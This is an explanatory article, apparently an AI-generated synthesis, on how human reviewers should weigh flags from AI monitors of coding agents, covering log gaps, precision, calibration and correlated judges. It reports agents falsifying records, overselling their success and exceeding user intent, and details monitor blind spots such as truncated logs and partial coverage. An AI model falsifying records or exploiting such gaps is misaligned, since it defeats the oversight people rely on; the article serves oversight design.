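# How far a human reviewer should rely on evidence flagged by an AI monitor

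## What a flag contains and what a reviewer can check

An AI monitor is an automated system, today usually a language model, that checks records of what people or AI agents did and flags those that appear to show a policy violation. Software companies use monitors to check the sessions of coding agents (AI systems that write and execute code largely on their own), chatbot conversations, and recordings of how visitors use a website. A human reviewer decides what to do about each flag, often without opening the record.

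Reviewers depend on flags because there is too much material to read in full. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched those transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts alone. Routine monitoring sends far fewer cases to people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's account on rud.is of the company's own report, puts the number at about 50 a week, after a second automated stage has filtered out false alarms. Individual records have also grown. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single research task in which an AI agent and the sub-agents it launched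 produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which is more than anyone would read in full to settle one flag.

Here, a record is the underlying input that the monitor read, such as a log, transcript, file or database entry. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) lists what an AI system's logs can include: the instructions a model received, its responses and reasoning, its calls to outside tools and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

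### An invented example

A software company lets coding agents work on its code but forbids sending credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a computer system) outside the company. A monitor checks the agents' sessions against this rule and adds a flag to the review queue with the heading "API key sent to external host". An API key is a credential that one program presents to another. The flag lists high severity, a confidence of 0.93 and one quoted line, a shell command in which the agent posts a file to a host called build-relay and fills the authorization header from a variable named DEPLOY_KEY.

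The evidence packet is everything the reviewer sees with a flag. Here it contains a heading, a severity, a score and a quotation. Other monitors add a summary and stated reasons.

The reviewer can't tell from this packet which of several quite different events produced it, even though it looks conclusive. The agent may have leaked a working key to a stranger's server. A person may have refused the command after the agent proposed it. The variable may have held a dummy value for testing. Or build-relay may belong to the supplier that issued the key, in which case presenting the key there is ordinary use and it is unclear whether the rule covers that.

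### From event to decision

A log records part of what happens on a computer, and its settings determine how much. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation on exporting activity data from its coding agent Claude Code, describes these settings in unusual detail. By default, the export redacts the text of prompts and omits what the agent passed to its tools. The log of the invented session would then show that a shell command ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out, but not the command itself. If an administrator turns the details on, the log keeps the arguments of each tool call, but truncates any value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set to about 4,000 characters.

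Other gaps in the same log also affect the example. If someone refuses a command, the log contains a decision event but no result event, so a reader has to notice that the result is missing. Tool output appears only if an administrator has chosen to record it and the tool returns successfully. A program that the agent starts does not inherit the export settings, so the log can include the line that launched a script but omit a network request made inside it. When staff call the agent from a shared channel, it works under the organisation's common identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who asked. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, sessions of Cowork, another of the company's agents, export only metadata if they begin on the web or in the mobile app.

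Sometimes a reviewer gets no flags at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic. The raw transcripts survived, but nothing pointed a reviewer to them. Agents can also tamper with the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated after one incident.

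The monitor then receives part of the log. For example, Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for searching transcripts, introduced in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents that, by default, the tool's language-model scanner removes system messages, which hold the operator's standing instructions to the agent, before the model reads the transcript. If the company's system message tells its agents to upload finished builds to build-relay with the deployment key, a monitor with this default would never receive that instruction, and the evidence packet could not include it.

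Because models often struggle with long inputs and overlook material in the middle, Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long records into chunks and filtering out message types that do not matter. This is sensible, but it can put the upload in one chunk and an engineer's approval of it in another. Some monitors read only what the model wrote and not the prompt it was answering. Others read both, but only for a sample of the traffic. According to rud.is, one monitor at Anthropic covers 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software and 0.02% of the traffic that fits no other category, so the absence of flags in that last group is very weak evidence that nothing happened there. The agent's reasoning may also reach the monitor in full, as a summary or in redacted form. An April 2026 release of Inspect Scout added labels that distinguish the three (Meridian Labs, 2026).

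The monitor uses this input to produce a score and reasons. The scanner in Inspect Scout asks a language model a question ("Did the assistant refuse the user's request?"), requests an explanation that cites message numbers, and returns a value, the answer, the explanation and the references. The analytics firm PostHog offers a monitor that returns a yes or no, a plain-language rationale with timestamps, and a confidence between 0 and 1, which PostHog's *Scanner types* defines as how sure the model is about the result. The 0.93 in the example is this kind of confidence score. A reviewer can't take it to mean that 93 of every 100 such flags are right unless someone has compared past scores with past outcomes, and Dubois and colleagues caution that models' confidence may be poorly calibrated.

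The reasons a monitor gives can also be wrong. Dubois and colleagues write that scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't there. They recommend making the model cite the relevant passage, which reduces these false reports and makes the others easier to check. The UK AISI documentation includes a simpler monitor, a keyword search for "password", "secret" or "token" in an agent's messages, which would match even a message in which the agent declines to print a token. The tool that Pilditch and colleagues present labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which they point out may differ from what the sub-agents did.

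Finally, the packet reaches the reviewer, who dismisses the flag, escalates it to someone else or acts on it, for instance by revoking the key or suspending the agent. According to Meridian Labs, when a reviewer opens a result in Inspect Scout, the model's explanation appears with links to the messages it cites. The reviewer can follow the links but sees the monitor's explanation before the record, and people tend to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves (automation bias).

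### The three claims inside a flag

Every flag contains three claims that can be wrong independently. The first is that the record is sound, meaning authentic, complete enough for the question and attributed to the right person or agent. The second is that the record contains what the monitor reports. The third is that the reported conduct breaks the policy. A flag is right only if all three claims are true, and a reviewer needs different material to check each one.

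| Claim | In the example | What the reviewer would need to open |
|---|---|---|
| The record is sound | The log shows what this agent did, and nothing that matters is missing | The raw session log with its timestamps; the logging settings in force that day; the account and machine behind the session; a log that the agent could not edit, such as the company's own record of outbound traffic |
| The record contains what the monitor reports | The agent sent a real key to a host outside the company | The whole command and its result; any refusal or approval; the messages before and after; what DEPLOY_KEY held at the time; who operates build-relay |
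| The conduct breaks the policy | The rule forbids sending this key to this host | The text of the rule and its exceptions; the list of approved suppliers; the agent's standing instructions; any permission that a person gave |

A reviewer who finds the packet convincing and upholds the flag has not tested the first claim. The heading, the score and the quotation all come from one reading of the same log. If someone falsified that log, or it belongs to a different session, all three will be wrong but still consistent with each other.

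It tests little of the second claim. A careful reviewer can catch a packet that contradicts itself, such as one with a heading about an API key above a quotation about a file name. In the example, the reviewer might notice that the quotation contains a variable name rather than a key, and that a command does not show that the upload was completed. But the monitor selected the line, and the reviewer does not have the other lines that would change its meaning.

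A quotation proves even less when it is the agent's own statement about its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of coding agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions in one collection of transcripts and 0.1% in another. Overselling includes overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an unfinished task done. These rates are low, and most of what agents say about their work may well be accurate. Still, when an agent writes "I have uploaded the build with the deployment key", only the result of the command can show whether the upload took place.

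A reviewer can judge the policy claim from a packet better than the other claims, but only by assuming that the packet has the facts right. Context outside the packet often settles whether a conversation broke a rule, because the answer depends partly on who was typing and why, which the transcript may not show. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic rechecked the contractor conversations with a model prompted to flag harmful biological content, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from the company's own teams working on the same infrastructure.

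Verification means checking a flag against the record rather than the evidence packet, or checking the record against an independent source. Opening the session log in the example would test whether the monitor described it correctly, but not whether the log is genuine. To test that, the reviewer needs something like the outbound traffic record. A second opinion from another model doesn't count as verification if that model reads the same input. Pilditch and colleagues make this point about their own tool, which can query one model several times or several models once. They say that stability and agreement help in judging how reliable a label is, but that establishing whether it is correct requires comparing it with a ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgment. They leave the reviewer responsible for deciding what the evidence supports.

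The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reaches a similar position from the perspective of individual rights. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, including access to the information needed to understand and evaluate a system's decisions. If a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent in effect to an automated decision.

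### Two opposite mistakes

A reviewer can uphold a false flag or dismiss a true one. The first mistake harms whoever the flag names. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In the invented company, the harm would be smaller. A useful agent might lose its access, or an engineer might have to explain an upload that the rules allowed.

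The second mistake allows the violation to continue. If the key was real and build-relay belongs to a stranger, dismissing the flag lets the stranger keep using the key, and colleagues who see that the case is closed have a reason not to look again.

A reviewer could avoid dismissing any true flags by upholding every flag, or avoid upholding any false ones by dismissing every flag, but neither habit would be useful. Which mistake a given habit produces more often depends on precision, the share of flags that are real violations, and no single packet contains that number. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the action taken. Revoking DEPLOY_KEY takes minutes, and the company can issue a new key the same day if the flag proves false, but a report to management that names the engineer who started the session is much harder to take back.

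## Estimating how likely a flag is to be right

Precision depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that are violations, the detection rate is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

Suppose that agents at the invented company run 100,000 sessions a month, that 100 of these sessions break the rule on credentials, and that the monitor flags 90 of the 100. The other 99,900 sessions are innocent. The table compares what reviewers receive if the monitor flags 1% of the innocent sessions and if it flags 0.1%.

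| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 999 | about 100 |
| All flags | 1,089 | about 190 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |

The company has 999 innocent sessions for every violation. If a monitor catches nine in ten violations and wrongly flags one in a hundred innocent sessions, 92% of its flags are false, because even a small error rate across so many innocent sessions produces far more false flags than true ones.

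Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that a reviewer can work out on paper:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

Before any flag, the odds that a session contains a violation are 1 to 999. The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag points to a violation. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, so the odds after the flag are 90 to 999, a probability of 8%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 900 and the odds are 900 to 999, a probability of 47%.

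Catching more violations would barely improve precision. If the monitor caught all 100 violations but still flagged 1% of innocent sessions, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. To reach 90%, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The base rate matters just as much. With 1,000 violations a month instead of 100, 48% of the flags from the original monitor would be right, even with its 1% false positive rate. A team that has learned to trust a monitor where violations are common can therefore be badly misled when it uses the same monitor where they are rare.

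False alerts can be very rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced more than 10,000 false alerts, so the rate for these alerts must have been far lower.

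### What tests of monitors have found

The formula requires a monitor's error rates. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of published rates, from a test of 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. Each task appeared twice, once with a response that misbehaved and once with a response that did not, so exactly half of the cases were violations. Some violations broke safety rules or exceeded permissions, some gave in to a misleading hint, and some exploited a loophole in how the work would be judged. The monitor read the task and the response and answered yes or no. In another version of the test, it also had to name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence.

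Some open-weight models (which anyone can download) missed around 70% of violations, while the best monitors missed fewer than 10%. Monitors that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, only had to answer yes or no, it missed 15% of violations and wrongly flagged 36% of benign responses. When it had to quote evidence, it missed 7% and wrongly flagged 58%.

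A quotation in the packet does not make a flag more likely to be right. The longer prompt, which asked the monitor for quotations, increased false alarms in three of the four models for which Yang and colleagues give this comparison. The quotations may not have caused the increase, because the prompt also told the monitor to look for anything that might reduce safety or reliability. This result and the advice of Dubois and colleagues to make monitors cite their evidence can both be right, because a monitor can quote a line that is in the record and still be wrong to call it a violation.

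At the invented company, Gemini 2.5 Flash's yes-or-no rates would produce 85 true flags and almost 36,000 false ones, a precision of 0.2%. That forecast is probably much too pessimistic, because each benign response in the benchmark answers the same task as a violation and so tends to resemble one, while most of the company's sessions involve no credentials and are easy to clear. The benchmark's miss rate is equally hard to apply to the company. Many of the violations came from models that the researchers had steered with planted cues, and an agent that leaks a key by accident may leave quite different traces.

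Two tests of the same monitor can give different miss rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks a coding agent's risky actions instead of flagging them for a person. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample of 52 is small, the 95% interval around the 17% is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

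*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a later external test in which the same product missed as many as 81% of violations. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, the testers wrote 128 scenarios around four maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of code, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The product missed 115 of 142 violations and blocked 22 of 111 innocent actions. This is partly because it allows some kinds of action without checking them, so over a third of the actions never reached the monitor. Among the actions that did, the monitor still missed about 70% of violations. Another AI model supplied the labels, with some human checking, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap between the two tests is still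 far larger than chance in a sample of 52 would explain.

Rates also depend on what the testers counted. The 0.4% is a rate per tool call. If a session contains 50 monitored calls, and errors on different calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is about 18%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out more generally that an error rate per row of data does not determine the risk of an alarm per task when each task has several chances to trigger an alarm. The company counts sessions, so using a rate per call would make its flags look much more reliable than they are.

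False flags can make up half the queue even where violations are fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to catch agents that falsely claim to have completed a task. When its detector flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, which is 70 times the invented company's base rate. The strongest language-model judge found only 13% of the false claims when it flagged the same share of runs. The judges tended to treat a confident ending as a sign that the agent had finished.

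### Measuring precision on the company's own flags

The company can measure precision directly, without knowing the base rate, the detection rate or the false positive rate. It draws flags at random from the queue, has someone check each one against the session log, and counts how many are right. Since the log itself may be wrong, the checker also uses an independent source wherever possible.

Reviewers' past decisions are a poor guide to how likely a flag is to be right. If reviewers decided from the evidence packet alone, the share of flags they upheld measures how often they agreed with the monitor. A monitor with 8% precision would look excellent on this measure if reviewers upheld nearly all of its flags.

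Suppose the company draws 200 flags at random from the past year and upholds 60. Its estimate of precision is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for careless verification. Checking 800 flags instead would halve its width, to about 27% to 33%, but that may not be worth the work if the company would act the same way at any precision between 24% and 37%.

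An overall figure can hide large differences between kinds of flag. The same 200 flags might divide like this:

| Heading of the flag | Verified | Upheld | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key sent to external host | 80 | 24 | 30% | 21–41% |
| Password in outgoing message | 70 | 6 | 9% | 4–17% |
| Credential committed to public repository | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–72% |

A reviewer who applied the 30% to every flag would trust the password flags too much and the repository flags too little. Precision should also be estimated separately for each severity level, since a monitor's accuracy may well differ between "high" and "low" flags. Each group then needs enough flags of its own. With only ten flags in a group, almost any result is compatible with a wide range of precision, and the company would do better to sample more from that group.

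Results from Yang and colleagues give another reason to keep the categories apart. They trained a small model to detect insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero but raised its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the evaluation to 86%. Someone who had checked only the results for insecure code would have thought the monitor nearly perfect.

Checking a sample of flags gives no information about the violations the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor missed ten violating sessions among roughly 99,000 unflagged ones, and a random check of 500 unflagged sessions would have about a 95% chance of finding none of the ten. The 90% detection rate is therefore much harder to confirm than the 30% precision.

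The measurement also goes out of date. Monitors usually flag whatever scores above a threshold, and a threshold set on old data may perform differently on new data. Gao tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. One probe ranked cases well overall, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 violations, though Gao considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion.

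Model updates can have a similar effect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates to the underlying model shifted the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, while the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed. A team that checked only the ranking would have missed most of the damaging updates. Re-estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. For the invented company, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would add only about 100 flags a month but cut precision from 47% to 31%.

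Changing a policy's wording can matter even more than changing the model. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, added examples and counterexamples to the rules monitors applied to tool calls. One monitor's false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 clean actions, and it also caught more violations. Beno works for a vendor in this market and the tool calls were synthetic, but 21 of the 23 models improved in both respects. If the company rewrites its credential rule to say whether presenting a key to the supplier that issued it counts as sending it outside, the old 30% no longer applies to later flags.

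### What a confidence of 0.93 means

A monitor's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the monitor is right. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o, when judging other models' output, often gave confidences of 90% to 100% but were right much less often. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 39 and 47 percentage points, depending on the method. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which this training made calibration worse.

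Newer models may well do better, but good calibration on a test set would not guarantee good calibration in use, because calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half of the cases are violations. The odds of a violation before any score are 1 to 1, and a score of 0.93 corresponds to odds of 0.93 to 0.07, or about 13 to 1, so the evidence behind the score has a likelihood ratio of about 13. In the invented company, the odds start at 1 to 999. Evidence of the same strength raises them to about 13 to 999, a probability of 1.3%.

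The company can test calibration with the flags it has already verified, by sorting them into bands by score and comparing each band's scores with the share upheld. Suppose 110 of the 200 flags scored 0.90 or more, and 36 of these (33%) were upheld. Of the 90 flags with lower scores, 24 (27%) were upheld. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.93 should then put the chance that the flag is right at about one in three, and should treat a score of 0.75 almost the same way.

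Scores can be useful without being calibrated. If half of the high-scoring flags had held up but only one in twenty of the others had, a score of 0.93 would overstate the probability that the flag was right, but it would still be a good reason to open that flag first.

### When a second monitor agrees

A reviewer can easily ask another model about a doubtful flag, but how much its agreement adds depends on how it judges cases that the first model has already flagged. Suppose a second monitor checks the 1,089 flags from the monitor with the 1% false positive rate, and has the same error rates. If the two err independently, the second will confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed flags will be right. If it instead repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, it will confirm 81 true flags and about 500 false ones, and only 14% of the confirmed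 flags will be right.

Independence is a poor assumption for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

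effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide how two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. On one set of 1,000 items, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since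 a single model was right only about 68% of the time.

Choosing a model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but they also overlapped heavily between accurate models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between within-family and cross-family correlations among leading models on their main test. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one lowered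 the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

None of these experiments had models read agent logs, so the company should measure the overlap itself. It can run the second monitor on the 200 verified flags without showing it the first monitor's verdicts, which might sway it. If the second monitor confirms 54 of the 60 true flags and 70 of the 140 false ones, a flag it confirms has a 44% chance of being right, up from 30%.

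Reading the same record twice can still help a lot when the first reading is crude. Anthropic's auto mode uses a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter stops. Both receive the same input. The filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of real tool calls. Adding the slower check reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

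Rereading the same log cannot correct a false entry or supply an instruction that neither monitor received. Agreement between two checks adds more when the second draws on a different source. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a language model's judgments of the text of an assistant's answers with automatic checks on the trace of how the system had produced them. Across 60 cases, the two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The trace checks found slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which don't show in the text, while the language model found poor content that the trace checks had passed.

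For the flag about DEPLOY_KEY, the company's record of outbound traffic would be such a source. If it shows an upload of the right size to build-relay at the right minute, the claim that the agent sent something becomes much stronger, because an error in the session log would not normally produce a matching entry in the traffic record.

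## Choosing how much to verify before acting

A 47% chance that a flag is right is more than enough for some actions and far too low for others. Whether to act without checking depends on this probability, the harm the action prevents if the flag is right, and the damage it does if the flag is wrong.

### The threshold for acting without a check

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the harm averted by acting on a true flag, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting on many flags of the same kind then gives an average return per flag of

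p × B − (1 − p) × C

The return is positive when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

act if p > C ÷ (B + C)

In terms of odds, the reviewer should act if the odds that the flag is right are higher than C ÷ B.

Suppose the invented company counts harm in hours of staff time. Suspending an agent that leaks credentials saves 5 hours of cleaning up after further leaks, so B is 5. Suspending an agent that doesn't leak credentials loses 20 hours, because a team has to work without it until someone finds the mistake, so C is 20. The threshold is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. With a precision of 47%, suspending every flagged agent would lose an average of 8.25 hours per flag.

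B and C can be rough estimates. At 47%, suspending without a check would be the better choice only if C were below about 4.4 hours, which would mean the company had overestimated C more than fourfold. Leaving out harm to other people would be a worse mistake. If the company counts its own lost hours but not the damage to an engineer it wrongly accuses, C will be too small and the threshold too low.

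### When a check is worth its cost

Let k be the time it takes to check a flag against the record. Assume for now that a check always gives the right answer, although real reviewers make mistakes. If the company checks every flag and acts only on the confirmed ones, it never loses C, and the average return is p × B − k. With a half-hour check and a precision of 47%, this is 0.47 × 5 − 0.5, or 1.85 hours per flag.

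Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what the company would do without it. Below the action threshold it would do nothing, so the check pays if p × B is larger than k. Above the threshold it would act on every flag, so the check pays if the wrongful actions it prevents, worth (1 − p) × C, cost more than k. Together, these conditions mean that a check is worth making when

k ÷ B < p < 1 − k ÷ C

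For suspension and a half-hour check, the range runs from 10% to 97.5%.

| Precision | Suspend without checking | Check, then suspend if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −18.00 | −0.10 |
| 30% | −12.50 | 1.00 |
| 47% | −8.25 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 98% | 4.50 | 4.40 |

*Average return in hours per flag.*

The 80% threshold therefore applies only if nobody can make the check. At 90% precision, suspending without checking is better than doing nothing, but checking first is better still. With these values of B and C, however, a check that took more than four hours would not be worth making at any precision.

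When only 8% of flags are right, checking each one for half an hour takes more time than it saves, so the company needs a quicker first check. A reviewer might take three minutes to see whether the host is on the list of approved suppliers and whether a person refused the command. If this cleared 80% of the false flags and none of the true ones, about 290 of the 1,089 monthly flags from the monitor with the 1% false positive rate would remain, and 31% of these would be right. Giving only these the half-hour check would save the company a net 250 hours or so each month, whereas giving it to all 1,089 would lose about 95. Even if the quick check wrongly cleared nine of the 90 true flags, the company would still save about 210 hours.

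The same limits apply to the company's sample of 200 verified flags if B and C are similar for every kind of flag. For flags headed "API key sent to external host", the interval of 21% to 41% lies inside the range where a half-hour check is worthwhile, so a more exact estimate would not change the decision. For the password flags, the interval of 4% to 17% extends below the lower limit of 10%, so it is unclear whether a full check is worthwhile, and these flags should get the quick look first.

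### Temporary holds

A reviewer who can't check a flag immediately can often take a milder step than suspending the agent. In the example, the company could block uploads to build-relay until someone has read the log. Suppose this hold prevents 4 of the 5 hours of harm if the flag is right and wastes half an hour if it is wrong. The threshold for imposing the hold is then 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 11%, and a precision of 47% is well above it.

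Spending half an hour checking before placing such a hold makes no sense, because a wrongful hold wastes no more time than the check takes. Someone still has to check afterwards, since the time lost to a wrongful hold (C) is only half an hour if the hold ends soon. The company should therefore judge the whole plan of holding, checking, and suspending the agent if the flag is confirmed. This plan saves time on average once precision exceeds about 18%, and at 47% it saves a net 1.59 hours per flag. Checking first saves slightly more if a reviewer is free immediately, so a hold adds nothing in that case. If the flag would wait a day in the queue, and 2 of the 5 hours of harm would occur during that day, checking first would save only 0.91 hours, so the hold would be better.

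The chat platform Discord uses automated systems to compare uploaded images with known harmful material, and staff review the matches. According to the company's statement, reproduced in donn's forum post *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, an account under review should have lost only the ability to upload, but a software bug banned it and kept the ban in place after staff cleared it. Discord counted around 8,200 such accounts from May 2026 and another 200 on one weekend in July. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates the public acknowledgment to 7 July and lists grids, spreadsheets and chessboards among the harmless images. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's chief technology officer, who apologised and attributed only the last 200 or so bans to grid-like images.

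Discord says it has reinstated everyone affected by the bug. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a community note on the company's post disputes this.

According to Discord, the reviewers reached the right answer, but it made no difference to the users. In the example's terms, the company had planned for a C of half an hour but was imposing one of 20 hours. A reviewer who looked only at the flag and the image could not have noticed this. Routinely comparing reviewers' decisions with the current state of each account would probably have exposed the fault within days, and holds that expire unless renewed would have limited the damage. Both precautions take little effort, and the case for a low hold threshold depends on them.

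Some holds are also less reversible than they look. In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to the "No Kings" movement, which opposes some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend when it had protests scheduled across the United States. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta called the removal an error, caused mainly by a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour, and said that everything was working again. Critics suspected deliberate suppression. Even if Meta restores an account later, organisers can't recover the time they lost during a protest. Meta's Oversight Board, created to review its moderation decisions independently, argued that the accounts should have been in the company's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts additional review, and that this would probably have prevented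 the mistake. C was much higher for these accounts that weekend than for an ordinary account, which justified checking before acting.

### Levels of verification

Verification rarely makes a reviewer certain that a flag is right, so the action threshold still applies after a check. Suppose that reading the session log raises the probability that the DEPLOY_KEY flag is right from 47% to 90%. The remaining doubt is about whether the log is complete and belongs to the right agent. The company can now suspend the agent, because 90% is above the 80% threshold for suspension. But if correctly reporting the engineer to the police averts 50 hours' worth of harm and a false report does 950 hours' worth, the threshold for reporting is 95%, and the company needs evidence from outside the log before it reports anyone.

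More damaging actions therefore need more verification, as in this table. The law may set a higher minimum for some of them.

| Action | Cost if the flag is wrong | Verification before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Almost none, as long as nobody later treats the entry as a finding | None |
| Temporary hold | A short interruption | Confirm that the hold applies to the right agent or account and has an end date; know the measured precision for this kind of flag |
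| Warning | A false accusation, which the person can answer | Read the cited passage and what surrounds it in the record; read the rule |
| Suspension | Lost work or income until someone reverses it | Read every relevant part of the record; check exceptions, permissions and who was responsible; ask the person or team concerned |
| Report to authorities | An investigation that the company can't call off | Do all of the above; confirm the record with an independent source; have a second person decide |

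The table works only if the intermediate actions exist. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), the Oversight Board criticises Meta for having too few of them. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but objected that, for threats this serious, Meta's policy offered nothing between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a ban was to stop an account from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed such restrictions on this account ten times, and the violations continued. The Board suggested a fixed-term suspension or a period in which the user can read but not post.

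Without such options, a reviewer with a 47% flag and no time to check must either impose a ban that is probably unjustified or do nothing. Doing nothing also harms people. In the Board's case, nobody at Meta reviewed the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. In the first review that followed, reviewers removed a different post about her, and they found the threats only in the second. A temporary block on posting would have protected her while someone read the rest of the account.

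MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta as welcoming the decision, noting that the Board had upheld the ban, and promising an update after a review of the recommendations. However, the Board made no formal recommendations. It treated the case as a pilot and published principles for the whole industry.

A reviewer can reasonably rely on an unverified flag when the action is easy to undo and the flag's measured precision is above the action's threshold, as with the hold on uploads. The same is true when the harm would be complete before anyone could check. If an agent appears to be copying the customer database to an unknown host, B may be thousands of hours, and even suspension then has a threshold of about 1% or less. A reviewer can also skip the check when precision for one kind of flag is so high that checking each one isn't worth the time (above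 97.5% for suspension in the example). The company should still verify a random sample of these flags, since it would otherwise not notice if their precision fell.

A reviewer can also use unverified flags to decide which records to open first. A mistaken flag then wastes a few minutes of reading and harms nobody.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

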